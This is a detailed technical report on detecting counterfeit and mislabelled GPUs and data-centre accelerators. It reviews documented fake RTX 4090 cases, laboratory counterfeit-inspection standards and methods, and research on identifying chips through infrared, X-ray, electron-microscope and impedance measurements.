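The October 2026 case came from Viktor Veklich, a Russian repairer whose customer had paid 30,000 roubles (about $350) for a board without a cooler. *«Самая качественная подделка в истории»* (Dexter, 2026), on the Russian site iXBT, is the fullest account. A plain metal blank made to look like an AD102 sat on a board from an RTX 3090 Ti. The repairers wondered for a while whether they had a genuine engineering sample. The memory chips were also dummies, and Veklich admitted that he could not tell them from real ones.

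HardverFokusz.hu's *Hamis GeForce RTX 4090 kártyát lepleztek le* (2026), a short Hungarian report on the same video, instead describes the card as a converted RTX 3090 Ti with ordinary GDDR6 memory and adds that the colour and surface of the substrate were wrong. The metal blank is more likely, because Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* also describes dummy components. The Hungarian site may have confused the origin of the board with that of the chip.

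### Signs that disappeared and came back

The table compares the visible features of the fakes. A dash means that the reports do not mention the feature or leave it unclear.

| Fake | Engraving on the die | Components around the die | QR code | Substrate colour | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | convincing | wrong | – | – | wrong type and size |
| March 2025 | convincing | wrong | – | – | unlabelled on one card |
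| June 2025, first and second cards | scarred surface on one | – | wrong place | – | fake on one |
| June 2025, third card | – | right | right place | wrong | – |
| April 2026 | convincing | wrong | – | – | shaved and relabelled |
| June 2026 | wrong font and date | wrong | missing | – | scrap chips |
| October 2026 | convincing | – | – | wrong | dummies or wrong type |

The third card from June 2025 had its capacitors and QR code in the right places, so it would have passed the checks that exposed the fakes in March. In *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes*, Thubron quotes a post in which Uniko's Hardware called it "the next level of the 4090 scam". The post doesn't number the cards, but it also describes a badly coloured substrate and a loose frame, which fit only the third. Zhang found this card the easiest of the three to spot because its colour was so far off.

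If a counterfeit has the right capacitors and code but the wrong colour, the forger probably made a new substrate to copy the layout of an AD102, rather than reusing one from a GA102. The wrong colour reported in October 2026 would also fit this explanation. Making a substrate takes more effort than engraving a die, but it removes the feature that technicians had learned to look for. It also introduces new errors in colour, surface and fit.

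Forgers did not all improve at the same pace, however. The April 2026 fake was far more polished than the card with the correct layout, which appeared ten months earlier, but its capacitors were still in the old GA102 pattern. The plastic die from June 2026 was wrong in almost every respect. These fakes probably came from different workshops with different skills and sources of parts. An inspector should therefore keep checking for old signs even after some forger has learned to remove them. A GA102's capacitor pattern around a die marked AD102 is close to proof of a false marking, but a correct pattern is only weak evidence that the chip is genuine.

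Surface wear is a less dependable clue. Scars revealed one re-engraved die in June 2025, but in most of the other cases the surface looked right to the naked eye. The fake memory chips on the April 2026 card were identifiable only under magnification. TechRadar's *Fake GPUs have gotten so good* notes that the card also showed none of the usual traces of a swapped die, such as missing compound at its corners. Laboratories have better ways of finding a resurfaced chip, but these aren't available to someone inspecting cards with a torch in a server room.

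All of these checks require removing the cooler and knowing what a genuine chip looks like. The technicians compared the suspect parts with genuine ones or with photographs of them. An inspector could prepare photographs of genuine chips for each accelerator model before a visit. A manufacturer might also be able to match the QR code's contents against production records, but the technicians are reported to have checked only the code's position.

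### A sample made up of dead cards

The six reports cover nine fake cards, and none is known to have worked, partly because people send cards to repairers when they are broken. A buyer whose card works has no reason to remove the cooler and look at the die, so a working RTX 4090 with a false marking could go unnoticed for years.

It also reflects how the fraud works, since the sellers in June 2025, June 2026 and October 2026 offered their cards as faulty, to people who hoped to repair them or salvage the die and memory. As Dexter points out, this gives the seller a ready explanation when the card will not start. The forger therefore does not need a working chip, and can use a burnt-out GA102, a piece of plastic or a lump of metal. Failure to start is a poor sign of forgery by itself, because genuine cards sold as faulty may not start either. All four of the cards that Zhang received in June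 2025 were dead, and one of them was genuine. A rack of accelerators that the operator describes as broken deserves a closer look from an inspector, because the same excuse would work for fake accelerators.

Nobody knows how common the fakes are. Zhang's figure of three out of four can't be generalized because all four cards came from one customer, who had bought them from one overseas source. The technicians do not report how many genuine RTX 4090s they opened in the same period, and they have good reason to publish unusual cards rather than ordinary ones. The number of news articles is also misleading, since at least five outlets covered the April 2026 card, all based on a single video. Northwest Repair and Brother Zhang account for four of the six reports, so the record depends heavily on which cards those two shops happened to receive.

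There is little evidence about working fakes. In its coverage of the March 2025 cards, heise online said it was unknown whether working ones were in circulation, or whether GPU-Z, a program that displays what a card reports about itself, would misidentify them. In an unverified comment on a Tom's Hardware article, a reader described buying an RTX 4080 Super from Amazon that turned out to be a weaker RTX 4070 Ti, although the serial number on the card matched the one on the box. If the comment is accurate, this was the kind of substitution that is hardest to notice, because the card worked and the serial numbers matched.

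Some sellers ship cards without even a false die. Tom's Hardware's *Used RTX 4090 from eBay shows up with no GPU chip* describes a card with no processor or memory on its board. TweakTown's *Redditor buys RTX 5090 for around $4,000 from Amazon* (2026) reports that a buyer paid $4,193 for a used RTX 5090, the RTX 4090's successor, and received a card with no processor or circuit board. Removing the cooler is enough to reveal the missing parts.

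None of the documented fakes is an A100, H100, H200 or later data-centre accelerator, but this is only weak evidence that such fakes are rare. Few owners of a $25,000 accelerator would send it to a repairer with a video channel when they could return it to the server's manufacturer, and a company that had bought fakes might prefer to keep quiet about it. The signs that exposed the documented fakes may also be less useful for data-centre accelerators. The capacitor pattern reveals a GA102 passed off as an AD102 because the two chips have different designs and substrates. The H100 and H20 share a die, and if they also share a substrate, their capacitor patterns would be the same.

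The forgeries also all pass off a lesser chip as a better one. A smuggler who passed off H100s as H20s would need them to keep working. Polishing a die risks destroying it, as Tom's Hardware noted of the 2024 card. Changing only the board's label would leave no scars, wrong capacitors or fake memory for a technician to find.

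## Laboratory inspection of packages, markings and materials

Aerospace and defence companies keep equipment running for decades, so they often need chips that the original manufacturer has stopped making. They buy these chips from brokers, and specialist laboratories check them for counterfeits before they are installed. The laboratories have much better instruments than a repair technician, and industry bodies have written standards for using those instruments. But most of the laboratories' experience is with small chips moulded in plastic. An accelerator has a bare die with memory stacks beside it, so some of the usual tests reveal little about it. It also costs tens of thousands of dollars, so other tests would be too expensive.

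### Seven types of counterfeit

*Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) sorts counterfeits into seven types. Recycled parts come from used circuit boards and are sold as new. Remarked parts have false markings. Overproduced parts come from a factory that made more than its contract allowed, and out-of-spec or defective parts are rejects sold anyway. Clones are unauthorised copies of a design. The last two types are parts with forged documents and parts that someone has tampered with, for example by adding a backdoor to the circuits or firmware. Recycled and remarked parts make up more than 80 percent of reported incidents.

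Some of these types of counterfeit are unlikely for accelerators. Cloning an H100 would require a factory that could make a die with 80 billion transistors. An overproduced H100 would be physically identical to an authorized one, so only its absence from the manufacturer's records would reveal it. An H20 with firmware that reports it as an H100 would count as both remarked and tampered.

Guin and colleagues define counterfeits to include any part with "incorrect or false markings and/or documentation", which covers an H100 labelled as an H20. However, their example of remarking a new part is a commercial-grade part sold as industrial or defence grade. Laboratories work mainly for buyers who fear getting less than they paid for, so they have had little reason to look for parts that are better than their labels.

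ERAI, a private organisation that collects reports of suspect parts, publishes the most regular count of incidents. Its *2025 Annual Report*, by Akhoundov, records 748 parts for 2025, down from 1,055 in its *2024 Annual Report*. But 248 of the 2024 parts came from a single US government batch, and without them the fall is only about 7 percent. Worldwide chip sales rose by more than 25 percent over the same period. Akhoundov suggests that counterfeits did not rise with sales because much of the growth was in high-end AI parts, which are harder to fake.

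That may be true, but ERAI's figures aren't enough to confirm it. Independent distributors and test laboratories filed about 80 percent of the 2025 reports, and neither handles many accelerators, which mostly reach data centres inside finished servers. Supermicro, which builds AI servers, first appeared in ERAI's reports in 2025, though Akhoundov does not say what the part was.

ERAI calls most of these parts "suspect" counterfeits because there is "no widely accepted method" for establishing that a part is counterfeit, apart from confirmation by the manufacturer (*How To Spot A Counterfeit Part*). A laboratory can report that a part differs from a genuine one, but it often cannot rule out an innocent explanation, such as an undocumented change at the factory.

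### The standards in force

The main laboratory standard is AS6171, from the engineering body SAE International. Its general document, *Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2018), applies once a buyer has decided to use parts with an unknown chain of custody. Separate sheets cover each kind of test. According to ERAI's *How AS6171 Improves Identification of Suspect Counterfeit Parts* (2017), the standard sets a different sequence of tests for each of five risk levels.

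*CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year* (Das, 2026) reports that the 2018 edition was still current in April 2026, but that SAE was preparing a full update and holding back several finished sheets to release them together. One of these, AS6171/23, covers whole electronic assemblies. This matters for accelerators because a forger can alter the board without altering the chip. The existing sheet on visual inspection, SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection* (2017), applies mainly to single chips and multi-chip modules, which include an accelerator's package but not its board.

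Independent distributors have their own standard for visual inspection, IDEA-STD-1010. ERAI's *Glossary Index* lists revision B, from April 2011, which is nine years older than the A100. The distributors' association has been preparing revision C because counterfeiters' "processes and expertise have advanced", according to CALCE's *A Introduction to the Upcoming IDEA-STD-1010-C*.

### Paperwork, markings and surfaces

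Laboratories usually start with the cheapest tests, which do no damage. An examiner reads the paperwork, records the part number and the date, lot and country codes, and looks at the part under less than 10x magnification. Guin and colleagues list the typical signs of forgery as bent leads, scratches, old solder and a "ghost" of the previous marking under the new one. The marked information can also be wrong. Das shows a fake Motorola microcontroller with no country of origin and a part number that differs from the genuine chip's. This inspection catches careless remarking and visible wear, but not a clean copy of a valid marking.

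For an accelerator, the examiner would compare the engraving on the die with the label on the board. Measuring the die would also help, because a measuring microscope can easily resolve the small size difference between an A100 and an H100. The visual-inspection sheet of AS6171 includes methods for measuring a part's dimensions and weight. The examiner would need the true width and length of each model's die, because manufacturers usually publish only the area.

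Forgers sometimes remove a marking by blasting the package with fine powder. Guin and colleagues recommend using at least 200× magnification or an electron microscope to find the traces. Examining one component in detail with an electron microscope can take several hours, and a large accelerator board may not fit in the vacuum chamber. A laser scanning microscope, which maps the height of a surface in open air, would suit such a board better. One of the AS6171 sheets awaiting release covers this method.

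These methods are meant for moulded plastic, which has a characteristic texture that sanding destroys. The back of a silicon die has no such texture because the factory grinds it. An examiner would have to compare the die with genuine ones, the only way to tell the factory's grinding marks from a forger's.

In a solvent test, the examiner wipes the marking with a chemical and checks whether the ink, or a coating that hides an older marking, comes off. The test takes minutes, costs very little and rarely harms the circuits, though it can spoil a part's appearance. A laser engraving has no ink to dissolve, so a solvent would have done nothing to the false "AD102" engravings on the counterfeit graphics cards. The test is more useful on text printed on a circuit board, where a forger might have painted over a part number.

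### Materials

Infrared spectroscopy identifies a material by the wavelengths of infrared light it absorbs. Laboratories use it to find residues of blasting powder, cleaning chemicals and coatings that the original manufacturer would not have used. Raman spectroscopy, which measures how a material scatters laser light, has similar uses. Neither method damages the part, and either would quickly have revealed the plastic die that a Chinese technician found on a fake RTX 4090.

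X-ray fluorescence (XRF) identifies chemical elements. The instrument fires X-rays at the surface, and each element gives off radiation at its own set of energies. XRF can also measure the thickness of a metal coating. In an example from Guin and colleagues, a part removed from a circuit board had a thicker coating on its terminals than a genuine part, and the coating contained lead. This is good evidence of recycling or replating, because many manufacturers have stopped using lead in their solder.

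XRF can't distinguish one accelerator model from another by the die, because every die is made of silicon. It would detect a metal blank like the one on the fake RTX 4090 from October 2026. It might also show that a repair shop had resoldered a package with a different alloy, though most of the solder joints are hidden under the package. But this would only show that someone had repaired the card, and data centres and their suppliers repair genuine cards too.

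### Looking inside without opening

X-ray imaging shows the internal structure of a package, generally without damaging it. Guin and colleagues give one example of parts from a single lot that contained dies of two different sizes, and another of a package with no wires between the die and the terminals. X-ray imaging is therefore a good way to detect a wrong or missing die, even when the outside of the package is perfect.

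An accelerator's die sits face down on thousands of tiny solder bumps instead of being connected by bond wires. The bumps show up well in an X-ray because metal absorbs far more of the radiation than silicon does. Different designs, such as the A100 and the H100, should have different bump patterns. An H100 and an H20 would probably have the same pattern because they share a die, and X-rays cannot show which compute units the factory has disabled.

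The memory might still distinguish some of these cards. The standard H100 gets its 80 GB from five 16 GB stacks, and the H20's 96 GB would need six stacks of that size. If the sixth position on the H100 holds a blank piece of silicon, an X-ray should reveal it, because the blank would lack the metal columns that run through the layers of a working stack. An inspector could then recognise an 80 GB H100 declared as an H20. But if the sixth position holds a real stack that the factory disabled, as Lynskey's unofficial reference suggests, the two packages could look the same. A laboratory could find out which it holds by X-raying one H100 of known origin. In either case, the X-ray check would not work on an H200, because all six of its stacks are in use.

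Acoustic microscopy uses ultrasound instead. The operator puts the part in purified water or alcohol, and the instrument builds an image from the echoes. Air and solid material reflect sound differently, so the image shows cracks, voids and separated layers. It can also reveal sanding marks and old markings on the surface. Guin and colleagues class the method as non-destructive, but they are discussing single components. Few owners would agree to put a $25,000 board under water, and removing the package first would risk damaging it. The method would be most useful when an inspector already suspects that a card's die has been replaced, since a repair shop's work is likely to leave different voids from the factory's.

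### Opening the package

To see the surface of a die in a plastic package, a laboratory has to remove the plastic, which normally destroys the part. The examiner can then read the designer's markings on the die and compare its layout with a genuine chip's. A mismatch is strong evidence of a wrong die, and a forger cannot fake the die's markings or layout by altering the outside of the package.

The silicon in an accelerator is easier to expose than in many other chips, because removing the heat sink uncovers the back of the die without chemicals. However, the circuits are on the other side, and to reach them from the front the laboratory would have to separate the die from the package, which would destroy the accelerator. Testing a sample of 22 H100s this way would destroy about $550,000 worth of chips, at $25,000 each. Some techniques can image circuits through the back of the die or identify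 a chip from its electrical behaviour, and these may avoid the loss.

Even tests that leave the part intact are slow. The University of Florida's *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (2018) reports that testing usually takes several hours per part and that laboratories therefore test only samples. At three hours each, 22 accelerators would take 66 hours of laboratory work.

These methods look for a false part or for traces of work on a real one, so they would find nothing wrong with the package of an H100 that had only a new label and altered firmware. The evidence of that fraud is on the label, in the firmware, and perhaps in the number of memory stacks.

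### How often the tests are wrong

A well-known early investigation tested the parts market more than laboratory methods. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, reported that it had used a fictitious company to buy 16 military-grade parts through online trading platforms. For 12 of them, the investigators requested real part numbers that were rare or obsolete, or paired with a date after production had ended. They invented the other four part numbers, so those parts needed no laboratory examination. All 16 parts came from vendors in China. An independent laboratory examined the first 12 with methods that included X-ray analysis and electron microscopy, and judged every one a suspect counterfeit.

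GAO showed that some sellers would supply anything a customer asked for. It could not show how accurate the laboratory was, because the investigators included no genuine parts that the laboratory might have wrongly flagged. They also chose requests that an honest seller would have struggled to fill, so the result does not mean that most parts on those platforms were counterfeit.

ERAI's data give a rough idea of how often electrical testing misses counterfeits. Of the suspect counterfeits reported in 2025, 24 percent had passed electrical testing, 12 percent had failed it, and the rest had no reported result. Two thirds of the parts with a known result had therefore passed. Akhoundov thinks the true share is higher, because laboratories often don't report that a part passed. But ERAI does not class a part as a suspect counterfeit if an electrical failure is the only evidence against it, so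 the figures omit some counterfeits that electrical tests caught, which biases the share upward.

This is a reason to combine electrical and physical tests for accelerators, but it gives little indication of how well either would work. A used chip sold as new normally passes an electrical test because it still works. An A100 sold as an H100 would be much easier to detect, because a benchmark could compare its speed with the H100's rated speed.

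More precise error rates exist for tests that detect ageing. Guin and colleagues describe an experiment on 313 microprocessors, in which researchers took 49 electrical measurements of each chip when it was new and again at four points during accelerated ageing. A classifier trained on half of the new chips then separated the other half from the aged chips without error. However, with only 313 aged chips and about 157 new ones in the test, the true miss rate could still be almost 1 percent and the false-alarm rate nearly 2 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

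Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020), in *Silicon Dating*, tried a different method on small microcontrollers. Over the years, software leaves a faint imprint in a chip's memory, which affects the values the memory holds at power-on. They used these values to correctly classify 84.1 percent of devices with the equivalent of five years' wear, and 92 percent when they knew which software had been running. For devices with five months' wear, the figures were 72.9 and 82.8 percent.

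Neither experiment tried to identify a chip's model. There is much less evidence for the physical tests. Guin and colleagues mention a lack of ways to measure how much confidence a test deserves. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (Vakil, Niknia and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard laboratory methods as costly, slow and poor at detecting recycled chips, but gives no detection rate. Das reports growing interest since 2024 in using computer vision for inspection. Such a system would have to be trained on images of accelerators before anyone could rely on it, because a training set of plastic packages would include no bare dies.

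A blind trial would provide the missing error rates. Several laboratories would each examine the same mixture of genuine and altered accelerators, without knowing which were which. A laboratory would have to examine 29 altered chips without a miss to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it misses no more than 10 percent of them. To show a false-alarm rate of at most 1 percent with the same confidence, it would have to examine 299 genuine chips without a false alarm. At $25,000 each, that many H100s would be worth about $7.5 million, although the owners would get them back if the tests did no damage. The trial would also need to include several kinds of forgery.

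### Scoring a set of tests

Because no single test catches everything, laboratories need a way to compare combinations of tests. SAE International's *Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016) uses a score called counterfeit defect coverage, where a defect is any sign of forgery, such as a sanded surface or a wrong die. For every risk level except the most critical, laboratories can use the method to find the sequence of tests with the highest coverage for a given amount of time and money.

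The calculation has two steps. If test 1 finds a particular defect with probability x₁, test 2 with probability x₂, and so on, then the tests together find it with probability

c = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…

The score is the average of c over all defects, with common defects weighted more heavily:

coverage = sum of (weight × c) / sum of weights

The table works through an example with invented numbers.

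| Defect | Weight | Visual inspection | Solvent test | X-ray imaging | All three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced marking | 5 | 60% | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Wrong die | 2 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Right die, wrong grade | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The coverage is (5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0) / 8, or 72.5 percent. Even so, these tests would never catch an H20 sold as an H100 if the forger had left no trace on the markings. The weights suit a market in which most forgeries are crude. An inspector who mainly feared a wrong grade might set them at 1, 1 and 6, which would reduce the coverage of the same three tests to 21 percent.

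Choosing tests by their score can make this worse. With the original weights, adding a second marking test that catches 50 percent of replaced markings would raise coverage to 79 percent. Adding a speed test that catches 90 percent of wrong grades would raise it to 84 percent. If the budget allowed only the marking test, the method would select it and still leave the wrong grade undetected. SAE's method partly guards against this by also listing the defects that the chosen tests miss or cover poorly, and by giving a separate score for each type of counterfeit.

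The formula for c also assumes that the tests fail independently. In the example, the visual and solvent tests together find 80 percent of replaced markings. But the replaced markings that an examiner misses may be the laser-engraved ones, which a solvent cannot remove. If the solvent test caught only markings that the examiner had spotted, the two tests together would find 60 percent, and the coverage would drop from 72.5 to 60 percent.

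The 2016 method does not cover tampered parts, which would include an accelerator with altered firmware. Das lists tampering among the additions to the updated standard.

### Reference samples

Most of these tests require comparing the suspect chip with a part of known origin, which the industry calls a golden sample. Without one, an examiner can measure an accelerator's bump pattern or surface texture but cannot tell whether the measurement is normal. When no golden sample is available for an X-ray test, Guin and colleagues advise laboratories to compare parts from the same lot with one another. This works when a seller has mixed fakes with genuine parts, but it would fail at a data centre whose operator had altered every chip in the same way, because the chips would all match.

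One reference chip is enough for features that never vary within a version, such as the position of a capacitor. Measurements such as coating thickness or surface roughness differ slightly from one genuine chip to the next, so they require more. Suppose that a laboratory has measured n genuine chips and flags any chip outside the range that it has seen. The chance that it will wrongly flag the next genuine chip is

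2 / (n + 1)

If a laboratory flags any chip whose measurement falls outside the range of its reference chips, it will sometimes flag a genuine one, because a genuine chip is as likely as any of the others to have the highest or lowest value in the group. With three reference chips, the chance of such a false alarm is 50 percent. Reducing it to 5 percent takes 39 reference chips, and reducing it to 1 percent takes 199. A laboratory that made several such measurements on each chip would need even more.

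An inspectorate would also need references for every version of a model, and the H100 alone has at least four. Genuine cards of the same version could differ too, if Nvidia changed a memory supplier or a substrate during production. Nvidia would know about such changes, but ERAI notes that laboratories often struggle to get help from manufacturers, especially with parts bought outside authorised channels. Resold and smuggled accelerators are also sold outside those channels, so an inspectorate would probably need a formal agreement with Nvidia to get that help.

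Failed accelerators could make the references much cheaper. A failed H100 with a documented history has the same die, solder bumps and memory stacks as a working one, and X-ray imaging, surface microscopy and XRF do not require a working chip. Its owner would also have little reason to object to a laboratory taking it apart. At the US supercomputing centre's replacement rate, a site with 2,000 chips would take more than four years to supply 39, but a company with 100,000 could supply 450 a year.

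## Experiments that identify a chip from its silicon

A forger can engrave a new marking on a die but cannot rearrange the billions of transistors inside it, so researchers have tried to check chips by photographing their circuits or measuring how they respond to electrical signals. Much of this research is on detecting hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits secretly added to a chip, and nearly all of it uses chips far smaller than an accelerator. Distinguishing an A100's die from an H100's is much easier than finding a Trojan because the two designs differ almost everywhere. Two models built on the same die are harder to tell apart, since their circuits may look identical.

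### Infrared photographs

Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above about 1,000 nanometres. Huang (2023) used this to photograph circuits through the back of the die, a method he calls IRIS. Light of about 1,050 nanometres from a lamp passes through the silicon, reflects off the transistors and the lowest layer of wiring, and enters a slightly modified digital camera. The chip can stay on its circuit board, and the light does not damage it.

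The wavelength limits the detail to about one micrometre. bunnie studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* shows images of one processor made on a 130-nanometre process and another made on a 22-nanometre process (smaller numbers mean smaller transistors). Single logic gates are visible on the first. On the second, a gate can be only a few pixels wide, and the image can only rule out hidden circuits larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops, which store one bit each. Nvidia's accelerators use finer processes than either, so their gates would blur together.

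An examiner should be able to identify a die design without seeing the gates, by counting the compute units (SMs) and comparing their arrangement with a photograph of a genuine die. The H100's 144 SMs cover most of its 814 square millimetres, so each must occupy at least 2.8 square millimetres and be about 1.7 millimetres wide. That width is more than a thousand times the smallest detail in an IRIS image. Huang thinks that checking at this level would be "sufficient to deter most counterfeits or substitutions". This is reasonable, but Huang does not report a trial with substituted chips, and neither of the two processors is an accelerator.

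In the *IRIS* slides, from a talk in December 2024, bunnie puts the cost of a microscope at under €300 if the user adjusts it by hand and about €5,000 if it is automatic. The automatic version scans a square millimetre in seconds. At five seconds per square millimetre, scanning an H100's die would take a little over an hour, and stitching the images together would take longer. A photograph of one corner at low magnification might be enough to recognise the design, and would take far less time.

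IRIS works only on chips with an exposed silicon back. Removing an accelerator's heat sink and cleaning off the thermal paste exposes it. The method also requires silicon with few added impurities. According to the slides, the kind that TSMC uses is suitable, and TSMC makes Nvidia's data-centre dies. Images of real dies would be worse because grinding at the factory leaves fine ridges that scatter the light, as they did on the 22-nanometre chip, and because engraved markings can disturb the automatic focus. Huang says the method fails completely on chips with backside power delivery, a newer design that puts metal wiring on the back of the die.

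*Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) describes getting sharper infrared images by placing a silicon hemisphere against the back of the chip as a lens. Light has a shorter wavelength inside silicon, about 300 nanometres for Huang's lamp, so the lens could in theory show details of about 150 nanometres. An inspector checking for the wrong die would gain little from this, because the compute units are easy to see without the lens.

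Slowing an H100 could make it pass for an A100 in a speed test, but it would not change the chip's layout. A photograph of the silicon would therefore expose an H100 declared as an A100 as easily as an A100 sold as an H100.

### X-ray ptychography

X-rays have much shorter wavelengths than infrared light and can show much smaller features, but lenses cannot focus them finely enough. Ptychography replaces the lens with computation. The operator moves the chip through a narrow X-ray beam in small, overlapping steps and records the pattern of scattered rays at each one. A program then calculates which structure would produce all the patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image of the wiring.

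*The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes the first experiments on commercial processors. The team bought an Intel Pentium G3260, made on a 22-nanometre process, for about $50. They cut out a cylinder 10 micrometres wide and imaged it with very intense X-rays at the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron, aiming for a resolution of 13 nanometres. They then imaged similar cylinders from other companies' chips and found details "like fingerprints" that were unique to each chip type. This is good evidence that the wiring identifies a design, although they did not report a blind test or an error rate.

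The team later imaged a 16-nanometre chip without cutting out a cylinder, by tilting the chip so that the beam passed through its thin side while the stage rotated it. A scan of a square 0.3 millimetres across took 30 hours at a resolution of 500 nanometres. A scan at 19 nanometres took 60 hours and covered an area 40 micrometres wide. At the speed of the coarser scan, an entire H100 die would take about 31 years. The instrument also could not scan the whole die, because its largest scanning area is 1.2 by 1.2 centimetres, less than a fifth of the die.

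Scanning a small patch of the die's wiring should be enough to distinguish an A100 from an H100. Preparing the chip would be harder than scanning it. The X-rays penetrate only about 30 micrometres, so the researchers had to polish the silicon of the 16-nanometre chip down to 20 micrometres. On an accelerator, the beam would also have to pass through the solder and the substrate under the die. A laboratory would probably have to remove the die from its package, which would destroy a working H100 even if the X-rays were harmless.

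Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues warn in *Data-driven ptychographic X-ray tomography* that X-ray radiation can destroy the circuits under study, especially at the transistor level. The dose rises with the resolution, so a coarse image would carry less risk.

Resolution has continued to improve. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports that its researchers reached 4 nanometres in 2024, on a sample less than 5 micrometres wide. The sample came from an AMD processor, according to Flaherty's *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record*. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which an upgrade of the synchrotron could in theory cut to one, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). In 2025, some of the same researchers still considered the method too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, *High-resolution,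 Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*).

Few inspectors could take a chip to a synchrotron. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that commercial laboratory machines usually have a resolution between 300 nanometres and 1 micrometre, and that the industry has no good option for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nanometres. The upper layers of a chip's wiring have the largest features, so a laboratory machine might still show enough of those layers for an inspector to recognise the design.

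### Electron microscopy

An electron microscope can resolve a few nanometres but images only the surface, so an examiner has to remove material to reach the circuits. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) gives the best measurements of how well this works. In the experiment, one team altered the design files of four chips, made on processes from 90 to 28 nanometres, so that the files no longer matched the chips in 40 places. A second team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the transistor layer and used software to compare the images with the files.

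The second team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, the small standard circuits that make up a chip. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms. Each chip was only about one to two square millimetres, and photographing it took 23 to 53 hours. At the rate for the 28-nanometre chip, photographing an H100's die would take about three and a half years.

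These error rates are for finding ten changed cells among hundreds of thousands, so they are far too high for an examiner who only needs to tell a GA100 die from a GH100. That examiner could photograph a small area at lower magnification. The University of Florida's *Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives imaging times for a chip 1.5 millimetres square that range from about half a minute to more than 30 days, depending on the settings. Its method uses images of a genuine chip for comparison instead of design files, which would suit an inspector who cannot get the files from Nvidia.

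In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with better software and found every change. However, all four chips used families of cells in which some pairs with opposite functions looked the same from the back, such as a circuit that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. The problem was worst at 28 nanometres. A spy could use such a pair to hide a Trojan, but a seller could not use it to make one accelerator design look like another, because the two designs differ in millions of other places.

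### Teardowns of Huawei's accelerators

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart for customers, has used destructive analysis on accelerators. In 2024 it bought a Huawei accelerator card, the Atlas 300T A2, and ground down the processor. According to heise online's *Surprise*, the chip was reportedly an Ascend 910B and contained technology from TSMC, which was not allowed to make chips for Huawei. In August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had finished its first analyses of the next model, the 910C. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the firm examined several samples and concluded that TSMC had made the 910C dies too.

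These teardowns show that a laboratory can trace an accelerator's die to its factory even when the seller has reason to conceal it. They provide little evidence of how often a laboratory would be wrong, because they included no test on a mixture of known and disguised chips.

According to Notebookcheck, TSMC said that the 910C contained the same die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024. That date fits the teardown of the 910B, so the two models apparently share a die. If so, a photograph of one die would not show which model it came from, but counting the dies in the package would, because the 910C has two and the 910B has one.

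### Two models with the same die

The H100 and the H20 do not differ in this way, because each has a single GH100 die. Infrared images, X-rays and electron microscopy should all show 144 units on each card, including those that are fused off. An inspector who photographed the die could rule out an A100 or a B200, but not any model that Nvidia builds on the GH100.

Examining the fuses might settle the question. The experiments described above did not attempt it. An electron microscope has enough resolution in principle, but the examiner would need to know where the fuses are and what each one controls, and finding this out would destroy the card. Nvidia may also impose part of the H20's limit in firmware, which leaves no mark on the circuits. Inspectors therefore have to read the number of working units from the chip or measure the chip electrically.

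### Impedance

One kind of electrical measurement uses the network of wires and capacitors that supplies power to a chip. Its impedance, or opposition to alternating current, varies with frequency and depends partly on the transistors in the die. Safa, Mosavirik and Tajik (2023), in *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis*, sent weak signals into this network at 5,000 frequencies between 1 megahertz and 1 gigahertz and measured how much came back. If S₁₁ is the ratio of the reflected wave to the incoming one and Z₀ is the impedance of the cable, the impedance of the board and chip together is

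Z = Z₀ × (1 + S₁₁) / (1 − S₁₁)

At frequencies up to a few tens of megahertz, the reading mostly reflects the board, while at higher frequencies the die affects it more. When the researchers switched on a microcontroller (a small, simple processor), the reading changed most between about 50 and 130 megahertz, because the chip's transistors had become part of the circuit.

The team measured 12 genuine STM32F3 microcontrollers and 10 genuine STM32F4s. For each type, they set a band of three standard deviations on either side of the average reading. They then aged one chip of each type by running it for 216 hours at 5.5 volts instead of 3.3, and damaged another STM32F3 with 6 volts. The readings from all three chips fell outside the band at some frequencies.

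The result is promising but comes from very few chips. Even with three out of three caught, the true miss rate could be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The false-alarm rate is unknown because the team did not test the band on genuine chips other than those used to draw it. Even if the readings follow a bell curve and the band is exactly right, a genuine chip would fall outside it at about 13 of the 5,000 frequencies by chance. The aged chips deviated over a continuous range of frequencies, which is more convincing than scattered points, but the researchers did not specify how wide a deviation has to be to count.

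The experiment also compared new chips with worn or broken ones of the same model. The two microcontroller types reacted to power in slightly different frequency ranges, so each model may have its own signature, but they were also on different boards. The experiment avoided complications that an inspector would face. The researchers gave the chips an hour to reach a stable temperature, so it is unclear how much a warm server room would change the reading. They used test boards with a built-in connector to the power supply. They also loaded the same firmware before comparing chips, because different firmware can change the impedance.

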